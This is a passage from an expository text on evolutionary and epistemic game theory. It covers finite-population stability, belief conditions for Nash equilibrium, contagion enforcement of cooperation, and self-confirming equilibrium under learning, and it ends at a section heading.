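### What survives in large populations

Crawford (1990), in *Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability in large- and finite-population "playing the field" models*, found that whether these differences disappear in a large enough population depends on whether the equilibrium is pure or mixed. In a "playing the field" model, a person's success depends on the behaviour of the whole population rather than on a single opponent. If success varies smoothly enough with that behaviour, every large-population ESS corresponds to a symmetric Nash equilibrium, and every strict symmetric Nash equilibrium corresponds to a large-population ESS. Both correspondences hold approximately in finite populations. For strict equilibria in pure strategies, the correspondence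 is exact once the population is large enough, as in the earlier example, where s resists the mutant in any population of 21 or more.

Crawford showed that, for mixed strategies, the correspondence between finite-population and large-population ESSs can fail even in the limit. As the population grows, a sequence of finite-population ESSs can approach a strategy that is not an ESS of the large population, and a large population can have an ESS that no such sequence approaches. In hawk-dove, the correspondence does hold in the limit, because the finite-population ESS approaches the half-and-half mixture.

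Neill proposed a test for populations that are large but finite and whose exact size is unknown. A strategy s passes if, for any mutant strategy m and any fixed number of mutants, the mutants earn less than the s-users in every sufficiently large population. With M mutants, the s-users' advantage, multiplied by N − 1, is

(N − M − 1)[u(s,s) − u(m,s)] + (M − 1)[u(s,m) − u(m,m)] + u(s,m) − u(m,s).

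As N grows, the first term dominates unless u(s,s) and u(m,s) are equal. So s must be an NSS, and if those two payoffs are equal, u(s,m) must also exceed u(m,s). The usual definition of an ESS does not include this last requirement.

The half-and-half mixture in hawk-dove fails this requirement because it earns −0.5 against a Hawk, which earns 0.5. No other strategy meets it either, because no other is a symmetric equilibrium, so hawk-dove has no large-population ESS in Neill's sense. Yet Neill treats it as a game for which Maynard Smith's criteria are adequate, on the grounds that the finite-population ESS approaches the infinite-population one. Both positions are defensible, but they use different standards. A researcher can use one half to estimate how often Hawk appears, but not to rule out every mutant.

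Neill gives a reason to care about surviving mutants even when they are a negligible share of a large population. Suppose two mutant strategies can each survive in small numbers and earn 1,000 against each other. If a few mutants of one kind are present when the other arrives, the two can take over together. Neill's test can also be more lenient than the usual one. In a game that pays 2 to anyone who meets s and 3 to anyone who meets m, the two strategies earn the same in an infinite population. But in a finite population, an s-user has one more m-user among their possible opponents than an m-user does, so s always earns slightly more.

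Rivasplata, Rychtář and Sykes (2006), in *Evolutionary Games in Finite Populations*, object that a handful of mutants should not count as a successful invasion. For stability, they require only that the mutants' share stay small and eventually approach zero, and they interpret payoffs as net growth in numbers. Under these assumptions, an ordinary ESS is stable in large enough populations if it has a positive payoff against itself. In their simulation, one mutant enters a population of 20, and mutants do better than residents until there are ten of them. The mutants roughly double each generation, so they pass ten after about four generations, and their share then starts to fall. This answers Neill's objection for a growing population, but not for one kept at a fixed size by food or territory, because the mutants can then remain near their break-even number.

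All these tests compare average payoffs and ignore luck. In a finite population of N individuals, a single mutant with no advantage or disadvantage still has a 1/N chance of eventually replacing everyone else. Molina and Earn proved that for any population size there are shared-good games in which a single mutant earns less than the residents but has a better than 1/N chance of taking over. This can happen because the mutant strategy does better once it is more common. They also found a condition that rules out a better than 1/N chance in large enough populations, at least for mutants who behave almost like the residents. The population size needed depends on the game and on how payoffs translate into reproduction.

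### When the finite-population ESS is a Nash equilibrium

Ania considers games in which the whole population plays together, like firms in one market. She argues that the finite-population ESS and Nash equilibrium usually differ, and identifies some games where they agree.

In constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs add up to a fixed total, a symmetric strategy is a finite-population ESS if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium strategy. If everyone starts with the same payoff and one player loses by deviating, the others must gain on average, so the deviator falls behind. Spite cannot work because a player who harms the others as a group must gain by it. The two conditions are also equivalent when any deviation changes the deviator's own payoff by more than it changes anyone else's.

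Competition over output meets neither condition. Suppose two firms each have a cost of 3 per unit, and the price is 15 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one expands to 6 units, its profit falls to 12, but its rival's falls to 8. If both produce 6, the price equals cost and neither makes a profit. If one then cuts back to 3 units, it earns 9, but its rival earns 18. Producing 6 is therefore the finite-population ESS. Ania notes that Schaffer showed this in 1989 for this kind of market. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* reports that when people must pay to compete for a prize, they also enter more often and exert more effort at the finite-population ESS than at the Nash equilibrium.

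Ania also proves that if copying the top earner never lowers the copier's payoff, every finite-population ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy. The converse need not hold. In her example, two firms set prices, and customers buy from the cheaper one or split evenly if the prices are equal. Demand is 10 minus the price, and producing q units costs q²/2. Any common price from 2 to about 4.29 is a Nash equilibrium, but only 3.33 is a finite-population ESS. At a common price of 3, each firm earns 4.375. If one raises its price, it sells nothing and earns zero, but its rival must serve the whole market and loses 3.5. At a common price of 4, each earns 7.5. If one undercuts to 3.9, it earns about 5.2 and its rival earns nothing.

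### Choosing between the two tests

The right test depends on how strategies spread. If people work out what each strategy would earn them, the analyst should use the no-gain test. If they copy the people they see earning the most, or if high earners have more offspring and the offspring inherit their strategies, the analyst should compare payoffs within the population.

The two tests can give different results only if people play against the same people they compete with for success. If owners play only intruders and copy only other owners, all the owners face the same opponents. An owner who plays Dove would then get exactly the payoff he sees Hawk owners getting if he switched, however small the populations are.

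In a single population where everyone uses s, a mutant m harms an s-user who meets it by u(s,s) − u(s,m) and gives up u(s,s) − u(m,s) itself. The two tests agree about m if N − 1 is greater than the harm divided by what the mutant gives up. In the earlier example, this is 1/0.05, or 20. If the mutant gives up nothing, the division is undefined and the tests may disagree at any population size.

In a mixed hawk-dove population, the number of Hawks at which no one gains by switching always differs by about one from the number at which Hawks and Doves earn equal payoffs. In a population of ten, an analyst needs to know how people revise their strategies to say whether to expect five or six Hawks. In a population of 1,000, the difference is a tenth of a percentage point, which is too small to detect in most records of play.

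## What the sampled players must believe

To work out what each strategy would earn them, people need a belief about how their opponents play. The no-gain test uses the true distribution of play, but people act on what they believe it to be. So everyone in a population may be content with their strategy, given their beliefs, even if the population is not at a Nash equilibrium.

### When contented players are at an equilibrium

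Suppose a game has n roles, each with its own population, and let x_j(t) be the share of population j that uses strategy t. A belief, for someone in role i, is a probability distribution over the combinations of strategies that people in the other roles might play. If one person comes at random from each population, the true probability of a combination is the product of the shares x_j(t_j) for all roles j other than i. The central result is then:

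- If everyone's strategy is a best reply to their belief, and every belief equals the product of the actual shares, the population state is a Nash equilibrium.
- Conversely, at every Nash equilibrium, these same beliefs make everyone's strategy a best reply.

To prove the first part, suppose a player in population i uses strategy s. Then s is a best reply to that player's belief. Because that belief equals the true distribution, s earns the highest payoff available in role i against the actual population state. The same is true of every strategy in use, which is Nash's condition. For the converse, suppose the population state is an equilibrium and everyone's belief is the product of the actual shares. Each strategy in use is a best reply to the other populations' shares, so it is also a best reply to its user's belief.

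Nash's own argument had this form, with players forming their beliefs from experience. They don't need to know other people's payoffs or whether other people are rational. In a finite population whose members play each other, the correct belief is the distribution of strategies that a person faces, which depends on that person's own strategy.

Correct beliefs are sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. Suppose all owners play Hawk and all intruders play Dove. An owner who wrongly thinks a fifth of intruders play Hawk still does best by playing Hawk, as does any owner who thinks the share is below one half. An analyst who finds mistaken beliefs therefore needs to check whether they lead anyone to choose the wrong strategy.

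### Wrong, differing and correlated beliefs

Wrong beliefs can leave everyone worse off. In a coordination game with two populations, suppose everyone in population 1 expects opponents to play A, and everyone in population 2 expects opponents to play B. Each person plays the action they expect from their opponent, so every pair mismatches and both players get 0. Any one of them would get 1 by switching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives a similar example with two individuals. Players would discover these mistakes after a single match, but they can stay wrong about situations they never meet.

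Beliefs that differ within a population can cause trouble even when they are right on average. Recall the hawk-dove state in which 60 per cent of owners and 30 per cent of intruders play Hawk. Everyone in that state could be best-replying to beliefs like these:

| Group | Believed share of Hawks among opponents | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of owners | 10% | Hawk |
| 40% of owners | 60% | Dove |
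| 30% of intruders | 25% | Hawk |
| 70% of intruders | 75% | Dove |

The owners' average belief is 30 per cent and the intruders' is 60 per cent, and both are correct. But the owners who play Dove and the intruders who play Hawk would gain by switching, so the state is not an equilibrium. A survey that reported only average beliefs would not show this.

Differing beliefs can also produce an equilibrium by luck. If half of each population expects 40 per cent Hawks and the other half expects 60 per cent, half of each population plays Hawk, which is the mixed equilibrium even though every belief is wrong.

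With three or more roles, people can be right about how each of the other populations plays and still be wrong about how those populations' choices are correlated. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) uses a game that is easy to restate for populations. Two people each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. A third person, the bettor, can bet on a match, which pays 3 if the coins match and nothing otherwise, or take a safe payoff of 2.

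Suppose half of each coin-showing population shows heads. The bettors know this but think the coins match three quarters of the time, so they expect 2.25 from the bet and take it. Under random matching the coins match only half the time, so the bet pays 1.5 on average, and each bettor would gain 0.5 by switching to the safe payoff of 2. The coin-showers have correct beliefs and cannot gain by switching. The only reason the state is not an equilibrium is that the bettors believe the coins are correlated when they are not.

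Some strategies make sense only if one believes in such a correlation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles can choose x, which pays 3 if Ann picks her first option; z, which pays 3 if she picks her second; or y, which pays 2 if Ann and Bob both pick their first option or both pick their second. If Charles is sure that they will coordinate but thinks both options equally likely, he expects 2 from y and 1.5 from x or z. If he thinks their choices are independent, y is never best, because the probability that they coordinate is then at most α, the probability of Ann's more likely option. He therefore expects at most 2α from y, but 3α from betting on Ann's more likely option.

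If the matching process links opponents' choices, a correlated belief may be correct, and the population may then be at a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

### What it means to hold beliefs fixed

Let μ(t) be the probability that a person assigns to the opponents playing combination t. The person's expected gain from switching from s to s′ is

Σ μ(t)[u(s′,t) − u(s,t)],

where the sum runs over all combinations t. The same μ applies to both strategies. The person's beliefs are fixed in the sense that they expect opponents to do the same things whether they switch or not. They may still revise those beliefs later, on new evidence.

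Within a single match, the rules of the game justify this, because both people choose at the same time and the opponent cannot respond to a switch. A response in later matches is harder to rule out. Someone who meets a Hawk today may behave differently tomorrow, and that change may eventually affect the person who played Hawk.

Anonymity makes an opponent's reaction to a switch less of a concern, because the opponent cannot single out the person who switched and can only change how they treat everyone. A large population also helps, since among 1,000 people the probability of meeting the same opponent in the next round is 1/999. The reaction can still return through other people, but that takes time. If each affected person affects one more each round, the number affected at most doubles per round, so reaching all 1,000 people takes at least ten rounds.

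Whether ten rounds is a long time depends on how much people care about the future. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning that a payoff one round from now is worth δ times as much as the same payoff today. If δ is 0.5, a loss ten rounds away counts for about a thousandth of its size, and a person can reasonably ignore it. If δ is 0.99, it counts for about 90 per cent. A large population gives little protection against reactions of this kind, because twenty doublings are enough to reach a million people.

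*A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) describes a line of research begun by Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990. It shows that every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game approaches an equilibrium of the single game as the population grows, if the discount factor stays the same and each person's action has little effect on the overall signals that others see. The first condition rules out people who become more patient as the population grows. The second rules out cases like the earlier public-goods example, in which newcomers could see a single free-rider and stopped contributing.

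A player can also have reason to expect a reaction when nobody else is thinking ahead. Ellison (1997), in *Learning from Personal Experience*, added one rational player to a large population whose members learn from their own matches. Such learning spreads by contagion, so the rational player sometimes has an incentive to look beyond the current payoff. In a coordination game, the rational player might play A at a loss against people who currently favour B. If this persuades a few of them to play A, they may persuade others, and the rational player gains later from meeting more A-players.

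### Cooperation through spreading punishment

The donation game is a prisoner's dilemma. In its only Nash equilibrium, everyone defects (refuses to help), although both players would prefer mutual help. With the earlier payoffs, two helpers get 2 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a helper gets 3 while the helper gets −1.

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a population of strangers can sustain universal help. People meet at random in every round, see only what happens in their own matches, and never learn who their opponents are. Everyone follows a contagion strategy, which means they help until a match in which somebody defects, then defect against everyone afterward. A single defection therefore spreads through later matches until nobody helps.

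*A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria* (Camera and Gioffré, 2014) gives formulas for working out small cases. With four people, the first defector meets a helper and gets 3, and the helper then becomes a defector too. In the next round the two defectors meet each other with probability 1/3, and otherwise they turn the remaining two helpers into defectors. With future meetings discounted, the first defector can expect to meet (3 + δ)/(3 − δ) helpers, including the first, and gets 3 from each. Someone who keeps helping gets 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. Helping is at least as good as defecting when δ is 0.535 or more.

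The same calculation for larger populations gives:

| Population size | Helpers the first defector ever meets, on average (undiscounted) | Lowest δ at which helping is best |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.535 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.610 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.681 |

Universal help is therefore stable among ten people with a discount factor of, say, 0.8, although it fails the no-gain test for the single game because anyone who defects gains 1 in that round. People still help because they expect a defection to change how others play later, so their beliefs are not fixed. The pattern is a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which a strategy is a plan for the whole sequence of matches.

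An analyst who saw only that everyone helped could not tell whether people feared a reaction to defection or had misunderstood the payoffs. Watching someone who has just met a defector would reveal more, because a person following the contagion strategy then stops helping strangers who had nothing to do with the defection.

### Whether people would carry out the punishment

The threat works only if people expect others to carry it out, but a patient person can lose more than she gains by doing so. Suppose that in a population of ten, a helper has just met the first defector. If she starts defecting too, she gains 1 in the next match, whoever she meets. But she also spreads the defection, so she can expect to meet fewer helpers later. By Camera and Gioffré's formulas, she would do better to help for another round if δ is above about 0.96.

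Above that level, the contagion strategy is still a Nash equilibrium, because nobody defects and so nobody has to carry out the threat. But it is not a sequential equilibrium, which also requires people's plans to be best for them after unexpected events, given reasonable beliefs about what has happened. Kandori's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that people lose enough by helping a defector. For a given population size and gain from defecting, contagion is a sequential equilibrium if this loss is large enough and people are patient enough. According to Camera and Gioffré, the loss is always large enough if it is at least N − 2 times the benefit of mutual help over mutual defection. For ten people in the donation game, that threshold is 16, while the actual loss is 1. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, notes that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

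*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) removed this requirement by making the punishment milder. After each round, everyone sees the same random number, which determines whether the punishment continues, with probability q, or everyone ignores the past and starts helping again. This has the same effect on incentives as multiplying the discount factor δ by q. For ten people with δ = 0.99, a q of about 0.69 lowers the product to 0.681, at which a person is just willing to help if nobody has defected yet. Someone who has met a defector is then willing to punish, because one more defector makes less difference when others are already spreading the defection.

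Ellison also showed that patient players can do without the public random number by treating the sequence of rounds as several separate games. If ten people with δ = 0.99 split their rounds into ten games, a defection in round 3 affects behaviour only in rounds 13, 23 and so on. The discount factor from one of those rounds to the next is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which is high enough for people to help and low enough for them to punish. With either method, sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma of this kind and at any fixed population size.

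Contagion is harder to use in other games. If a seller cheats a buyer early on, the buyer may reasonably think that only one seller is cheating. She would then lose a good trade by refusing to trust the next seller, so she has no reason to spread the punishment. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, solve this with an opening phase in which sellers build trust by not cheating. According to Pei, buyers who see cheating in that phase react only after it ends. By then they expect many others to have seen cheating too, so withholding trust is worthwhile.

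### Why a few committed defectors matter

Under permanent punishment, one mistake eventually ends cooperation. Ellison's random pardon allows a population to recover from rare, independent mistakes. People who always defect are a more serious problem, because they restart the spread of defection after every pardon. Ellison wrote that in large populations it may be "fairly implausible" to assume that everyone is rational and knows how the others play.

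Sugaya and Wolitzky turned this concern into a theorem. They suppose that some members of the population are committed to defecting and that nobody knows exactly how many. A rational person who always defects makes the population look as if it had one more committed defector. If, for nearly every n, the population is about equally likely to have n or n + 1 committed defectors, others can hardly detect the difference, so the person has little reason to fear punishment.

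If payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, a committed defector's expected payoff at a symmetric equilibrium can exceed a rational person's by at most the distance between two probability distributions. Both describe the number of people who always defect, the first when the rational person follows the equilibrium and the second when that person always defects too. If each person is committed independently of the others, this distance is about 0.37 in a large population with one committed defector on average, and about 0.04 in one with 100. But in the same population, a defector always earns more than a helper by at least a fixed amount, so the gap between committed defectors and rational people can be tiny only if rational people almost always defect as well. Cooperation therefore vanishes as the population grows, however patient people are.

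Players must be uncertain about the number of committed defectors. If everyone knew there were exactly three, a fourth would be detectable in principle, and the bound would allow any payoff gap.

Contagion is therefore a plausible explanation for cooperation in a small group whose members trust one another to respond, but a poor one in a large anonymous population. If strangers in a large population cooperate, an analyst should check whether they have information about their partners' past behaviour. Kandori found that labels such as a reputation or a licence, updated by a fixed rule, can support any mutually beneficial outcome. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) let people see a few of their partner's past actions and found a combination of strategies that sustains cooperation even with a few committed players. But the records need to be hard to hide, because Pei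 (2024) shows in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* that very long-lived players almost never cooperate if they can choose whether to disclose signals of what they did.

### Beliefs in a game played once

When people play a game only once, there may be no population shares for their beliefs to match. Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players would have to know about each other for Nash equilibrium to follow anyway. They call a player's belief about what the others will do a conjecture, and say that a player knows something if they assign it probability one.

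If every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the others will choose, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the definition, because each choice is a best reply to the others' choices. But the result applies only to players who already know what the others will choose.

Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two players' conjectures about each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational, and know the other's conjecture. Any action that Bob thinks Ann might choose must be a best reply to her conjecture, because he knows that she is rational and knows her payoffs and conjecture. Likewise, any action that Ann thinks Bob might choose must be a best reply to his conjecture. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best replies, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

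Players can be rational and still hold conjectures that are not an equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob each expect the other to help in the donation game, and each knows that the other expects this. Both are rational, so both defect, but neither realises that the other is rational. Their conjectures are that both will help, which is not an equilibrium.

The players do not need common knowledge, where each also knows that the other knows, and so on without end. This was surprising because many game theorists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in earlier work, had closely linked equilibrium to common knowledge.

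For three or more players, the theorem requires stronger conditions. Everyone must still know the payoffs and know that the others are rational, but the conjectures must now be common knowledge. The players must also have a common prior, meaning that their probabilities differ only because they have different information. Then all the other players have the same conjecture about any given player, and together these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

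The extra conditions do more than make players agree about each other. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a case of the betting game with a common prior, in which all three players know one another's conjectures and their rationality is common knowledge. Everyone agrees that each coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, but the bettor thinks the coins match three quarters of the time, and bets.

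If the conjectures are common knowledge, a player's conjecture about the others is the same whichever action the player's private information leads them to take. Under the common prior, each player's action must therefore be independent of the others' actions, so the probability of any combination of actions is the product of the individual probabilities, as it is under random matching.

### An equilibrium of beliefs

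In these theorems, the players' conjectures form the equilibrium, not their actions. Suppose Ann and Bob play the coordination game once, and each thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B. They can meet all the conditions of the two-player theorem while Ann chooses A and Bob chooses B. Their conjectures are the half-and-half equilibrium, but either would have done better by choosing differently. An observer of this one match could not tell that anything was in equilibrium. In a population, the half-and-half mixture describes what people do, so an observer could find it by counting their choices.

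The population argument for equilibrium assumes random matching, stable shares and correct beliefs about those shares, but nobody has to know how opponents think. The argument from knowledge requires people to know one another's payoffs, rationality and conjectures, though it needs neither a population nor repeated play. The difference is clearest when there are three or more roles. Aumann and Brandenburger mention that they could have dropped common knowledge and the common prior by directly assuming that conjectures are independent and that the other players agree about each player. They rejected this because they found independence a doubtful assumption about people's private beliefs. In a population, independence follows from drawing one person at random for each role.

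The main objection to the route through knowledge is that it doesn't explain how people come to know each other's conjectures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics have made a similar complaint since the 1980s, that it is strange to start from correct beliefs when players who choose simultaneously are supposed to be uncertain about each other. One reply is that history or culture can supply correct beliefs. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a car buyer who knows the salesman's statistics on how customers bargain, and so knows what he expects of her. They are careful not to make too much of the example, but it shows how a conjecture could become known. It also relies on a population of earlier customers, so it works best where the population reading is already available.

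The population route also has trouble explaining where beliefs come from. The theorem at the start of this section applies if people know the shares, but a car buyer who has met six salesmen knows only what those six did in response to the way she happened to bargain.

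## Beliefs learned only from one's own matches

If the car buyer met a thousand salesmen instead of six, she would know well how they respond to her usual way of bargaining, but she still might not know how they would respond to a different one. More matches reduce sampling error, but they don't reveal what happens in situations a person never brings about.

Some games leave no such gap. An owner who always plays Hawk sees whether each intruder fights or yields, so if he knows the payoffs, he can work out what Dove would have earned against the same intruders. Fudenberg and Levine (2009) conclude in *Learning and Equilibrium*, a review of research on learning in games, that when randomly matched people see their opponents' full strategies after each match, fairly simple learning rules can settle only at an equilibrium.

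In games with several moves, however, a strategy is a complete plan that covers situations which may never arise, and an opponent sees only the moves actually made.

### A false belief that nothing contradicts

Suppose each match pairs one person from population 1 with one from population 2. Player 1 chooses Out or In. Out ends the match and gives player 1 a payoff of 1. After In, player 2 decides whether player 1 gets 2 or 0, and prefers giving 2. In population 1, 60 per cent always choose Out because they expect to get 0 from In. The other 40 per cent always choose In.

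| Members of population 1 | Expected payoff from In | What they see player 2 do | Actual payoff | Payoff after switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% who stay Out | 0 | Nothing | 1 | 2 |
| 40% who go In | 2 | Give 2 | 2 | 1 |

Nobody's experience contradicts their beliefs, and everyone does what is best given those beliefs. But anyone who stays Out would gain 1 by switching, so the state is not a Nash equilibrium. Staying Out is best for anyone who thinks that no more than half of population 2 would give 2, so the Out-players don't have to be certain that they would get 0.

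In this game, no Nash equilibrium has some people playing Out and others playing In. Out and In would have to earn the same, so half of the people in population 2 would have to give 0, which they prefer not to do.

When everyone stays Out, it is harder to tell whether the state is a Nash equilibrium, because records of play would look the same either way. If population 2 would give 2, anyone in population 1 would gain by going In, so the state is not an equilibrium. If at least half of population 2 would give 0, nobody in population 1 would gain, and the state is an equilibrium, because a plan that people in population 2 never carry out does not affect their payoffs. Game theorists therefore often ask whether a state has a Nash outcome, meaning that some Nash equilibrium would produce the same observable moves.

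### One belief for each role, or many

Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, gave states like the 60–40 split their name. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best-replies to beliefs that their own experience never contradicts. Fudenberg and Levine (2003), in *Superstition and Rational Learning*, state the definition for populations. For every role and every strategy s in use, there must be a belief μ(s) such that:

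- s is a best reply to μ(s), and
- μ(s) is correct about opponents' play in every situation that can arise when someone uses s against the actual populations.

A Nash equilibrium requires the belief to be correct in all situations, including those that never arise.

According to *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026), Pierpaolo Battigalli had independently introduced the idea in 1987 as "conjectural equilibrium". The paper also quotes Friedrich Hayek's 1937 remark about markets that an equilibrium may exist "only because some people have no chance of learning about facts" that would change their plans.

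The definition attaches a belief to each strategy, so people in the same role can believe different things if they behave differently. Fudenberg and Levine call this version heterogeneous. In the stricter, unitary version, everyone in a role has the same belief, which must fit what all of them see. The 60–40 state is not a unitary self-confirming equilibrium, because the In-players see player 2 give 2, and nobody who believed this would stay Out.

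The unitary version suits a population whose members pool their experience, for example through gossip or published results. Fudenberg and Levine describe a model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson in which people occasionally see the results of every match in a round. The whole population can then eventually learn from one person's experiment. When people see only their own matches, the analyst needs the heterogeneous version. Experiments with games of several moves appear to produce the additional states that this version allows. Fudenberg and Vespa tested one of these states, in which some players stay Out, in *Learning Theory and Heterogeneous Play in a Signaling-Game Experiment* (2019).

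More false beliefs can survive when people observe less. For example, bidders in a sealed-bid auction that reveals only the winning bid learn little about the losing bids. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* also reports that greater risk aversion enlarges the set of self-confirming equilibria in pure strategies. People know what their usual strategy brings but are uncertain about the alternatives. Suppose Out pays a certain £1, and someone believes In has a 60 per cent chance of paying £2 and otherwise pays nothing. In pays £1.20 on average, given her belief, so she would try it if she cared only about the average. If she values money by its square root, In is worth 0.85 to her and Out is worth 1, so she stays Out and never learns whether her belief about In is correct.

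Still, experience rules out some states. Fudenberg and Levine showed that self-confirming equilibrium is enough to prevent purely speculative trade, because some traders must lose and will notice their losses.

### When self-confirming play has a Nash outcome

In a game with two roles, every unitary self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome. The proof replaces each role's plan for situations that never arise with what the other role believes that plan to be. This leaves the observable moves and the payoffs unchanged. Each role's belief is now correct everywhere, and its strategy was already a best reply to that belief, so the new profile is a Nash equilibrium. If everyone in the example stays Out, the new plan for population 2 is to give 0.

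With three roles, this rewriting can fail because two roles may each need the third to have a different plan. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a game in which player 1 can continue or hand the decision to player 3. If player 1 continues, player 2 has the same choice. If both continue, everyone gets 1. Player 3 cannot tell who handed over the decision. Player 3 chooses between L, which gives 3 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and R, which gives 0 to player 1 and 3 to player 2.

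Player 1 is willing to continue if the probability that player 3 will play L is at most one third, and player 2 is willing if it is at least two thirds. If player 1 expects R and player 2 expects L, both will continue forever, because player 3 never moves and so they never see evidence against their beliefs. This is not a Nash outcome, even though everyone in a role has the same belief, because no single strategy for player 3 would make both players willing to continue.

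For games with any number of roles, a unitary self-confirming equilibrium has a Nash outcome under two further conditions. People must believe that their opponents choose independently of one another, and the game must have "observed deviators", meaning that when something unexpected happens, the players can tell who caused it. The three-role game fails the second condition because player 3 cannot tell who caused the unexpected move. Games in which everyone sees all earlier moves always satisfy it.

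Levine and Fudenberg claimed a more general theorem in their 1993 paper, based on a condition on beliefs that they called consistency. Kamada disproved it with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) and proved a corrected version with a stricter condition. Games with observed deviators always meet the stricter condition, so the result still holds for those games.

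People may also avoid false beliefs by thinking about their opponents' payoffs. In 1999, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a version of self-confirming equilibrium for players who make such deductions. If population 1 knows that population 2 prefers giving 2, and expects it to act accordingly, nobody stays Out. In the three-role game, suppose player 3 gets 0 from L. If R always gives player 3 more, players 1 and 2 can both predict R. But if R is better for player 3 after one player hands over and worse after the other does, player 3's choice depends on a guess about who handed over. Players 1 and 2 can then keep disagreeing even if everyone knows all the payoffs.

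### What patient people find out

A person can test a belief by trying something that currently looks like a mistake. Suppose a newcomer to population 1 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone in population 2 gives 2 and a 90 per cent chance that everyone gives 0. Playing In once has an expected payoff of 0.2, which is 0.8 less than Out. But if the newcomer receives 2, they can keep playing In and earn 1 more than Out in every later match.

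Let d be the newcomer's discount factor, which depends on patience and the chance of surviving to play again. All later matches together are worth d/(1 − d) current ones. The expected benefit of trying is 0.1 × d/(1 − d), which is at least 0.8 when d is 8/9 or more. A newcomer who saw only a 1 per cent chance of success would need a d of about 0.99. Anyone patient enough to try gets 2 immediately and never goes back to Out.

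Levine and Fudenberg's *Steady State Learning and Nash Equilibrium* (1993) studies this process in populations where newcomers continually replace people who leave. Each person starts with a prior belief about how opponents play, updates it by Bayes' rule after each match they play, and chooses strategies partly to learn more about opponents' play. In a steady state, individuals keep learning but the population's overall behaviour stays the same. If lives are long and people are very patient, this behaviour is close to a Nash equilibrium.

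Long lives give people enough evidence to outweigh their priors, and patience makes them willing to accept lower payoffs now to gather it. If people live long but have little patience, they learn only what payoffs their usual strategies bring, so the population can remain at a self-confirming equilibrium that is not Nash.

The 1993 result assumes that lives become long first and patience increases afterward. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026) proves that steady states approach Nash equilibria regardless of how patience and expected lifespan increase together.

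### False beliefs that patient people keep

Patient learning also rules out some Nash equilibria. *Superstition and Rational Learning* considers games in which people see all previous moves and move at most once per match. If such a game has at most two moves, no chance events and no ties in a player's own payoffs, the only possible outcomes under patient learning are those of subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each planned move would be optimal if the player had to make it. In the Out–In game, this rules out the equilibrium in which everyone stays Out for fear of getting 0, so everyone goes In.

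False beliefs can last longer when the only people who could test them rarely get to act. The paper's example is the Code of Hammurabi, which made an accused man leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, but if he survived, the accuser died. In the model, guilty and innocent people are equally likely to drown, but everyone believes that the innocent survive. Accusers therefore expect to die if they lie, and would-be criminals expect accusers to tell the truth.

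Young people commit a few crimes to find out what happens, learn that the river often punishes them, and stop. An accuser could discover the truth about the river only by making false accusations, and he can accuse someone only after a crime. Since crimes are rare, he would have few chances to use what he learned. By contrast, the belief that lightning strikes criminals would not last, because anyone tempted by crime could test it by committing one.

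The earlier calculation shows that how often a choice comes up can determine whether a person tests. A person with a d of 0.99 who must choose Out or In every match values future opportunities as much as 99 current ones, far more than the 8 needed to justify a test. If the choice came up in only one later match in twenty, that value would fall to about 5, and the person would not test.

In another illustration from Fudenberg and Levine, people experiment with probability 1/t in their t-th match. Those who move in every match experiment about 7.5 times on average in their first 1,000 matches, and the number grows without limit. Those who move only when someone else experiments do so themselves with probability 1/t², so they average about 1.6 experiments even over infinitely many matches.

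A false belief of this kind can make everyone worse off. Suppose three players move in order, and each can drop out or pass. Whoever drops first gets 1 and the others get 0, but if all three pass, each gets 2. Player 3 would always pass. Player 2 would drop, wrongly expecting player 3 to drop, so player 1 drops. Patient populations can remain in this state because player 2 gets to move too rarely to make testing this belief worthwhile.

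Clark, Fudenberg and He (2022), in *Observability, Dominance, and Induction in Learning Models*, show that the result changes if the three players submit complete plans at the same time and see one another's plans afterwards. Player 2 then learns, without testing anything, that player 3 passes, and only the state in which everyone passes survives. Each combination of plans gives the same payoffs in both versions, so an analyst needs to know what the players observe as well as their payoffs.

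Experimenting can also make a sensible population look irrational. Clark and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 gets a payoff of 0 from Out, −1 from In₁, and either 2 or −5 from In₂, depending on player 2's response. Both In-strategies reveal how population 2 responds, so a newcomer who expects a bad response may choose In₁ as the test with the smaller expected loss, even though Out always gives a higher payoff than In₁. Entry is rare, and people in population 2 who see mostly In₁ when it happens will choose their best response to In₁. That response gives In₂ a payoff of −5, which helps keep everyone else in population 1 playing Out.

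### The mortal population game

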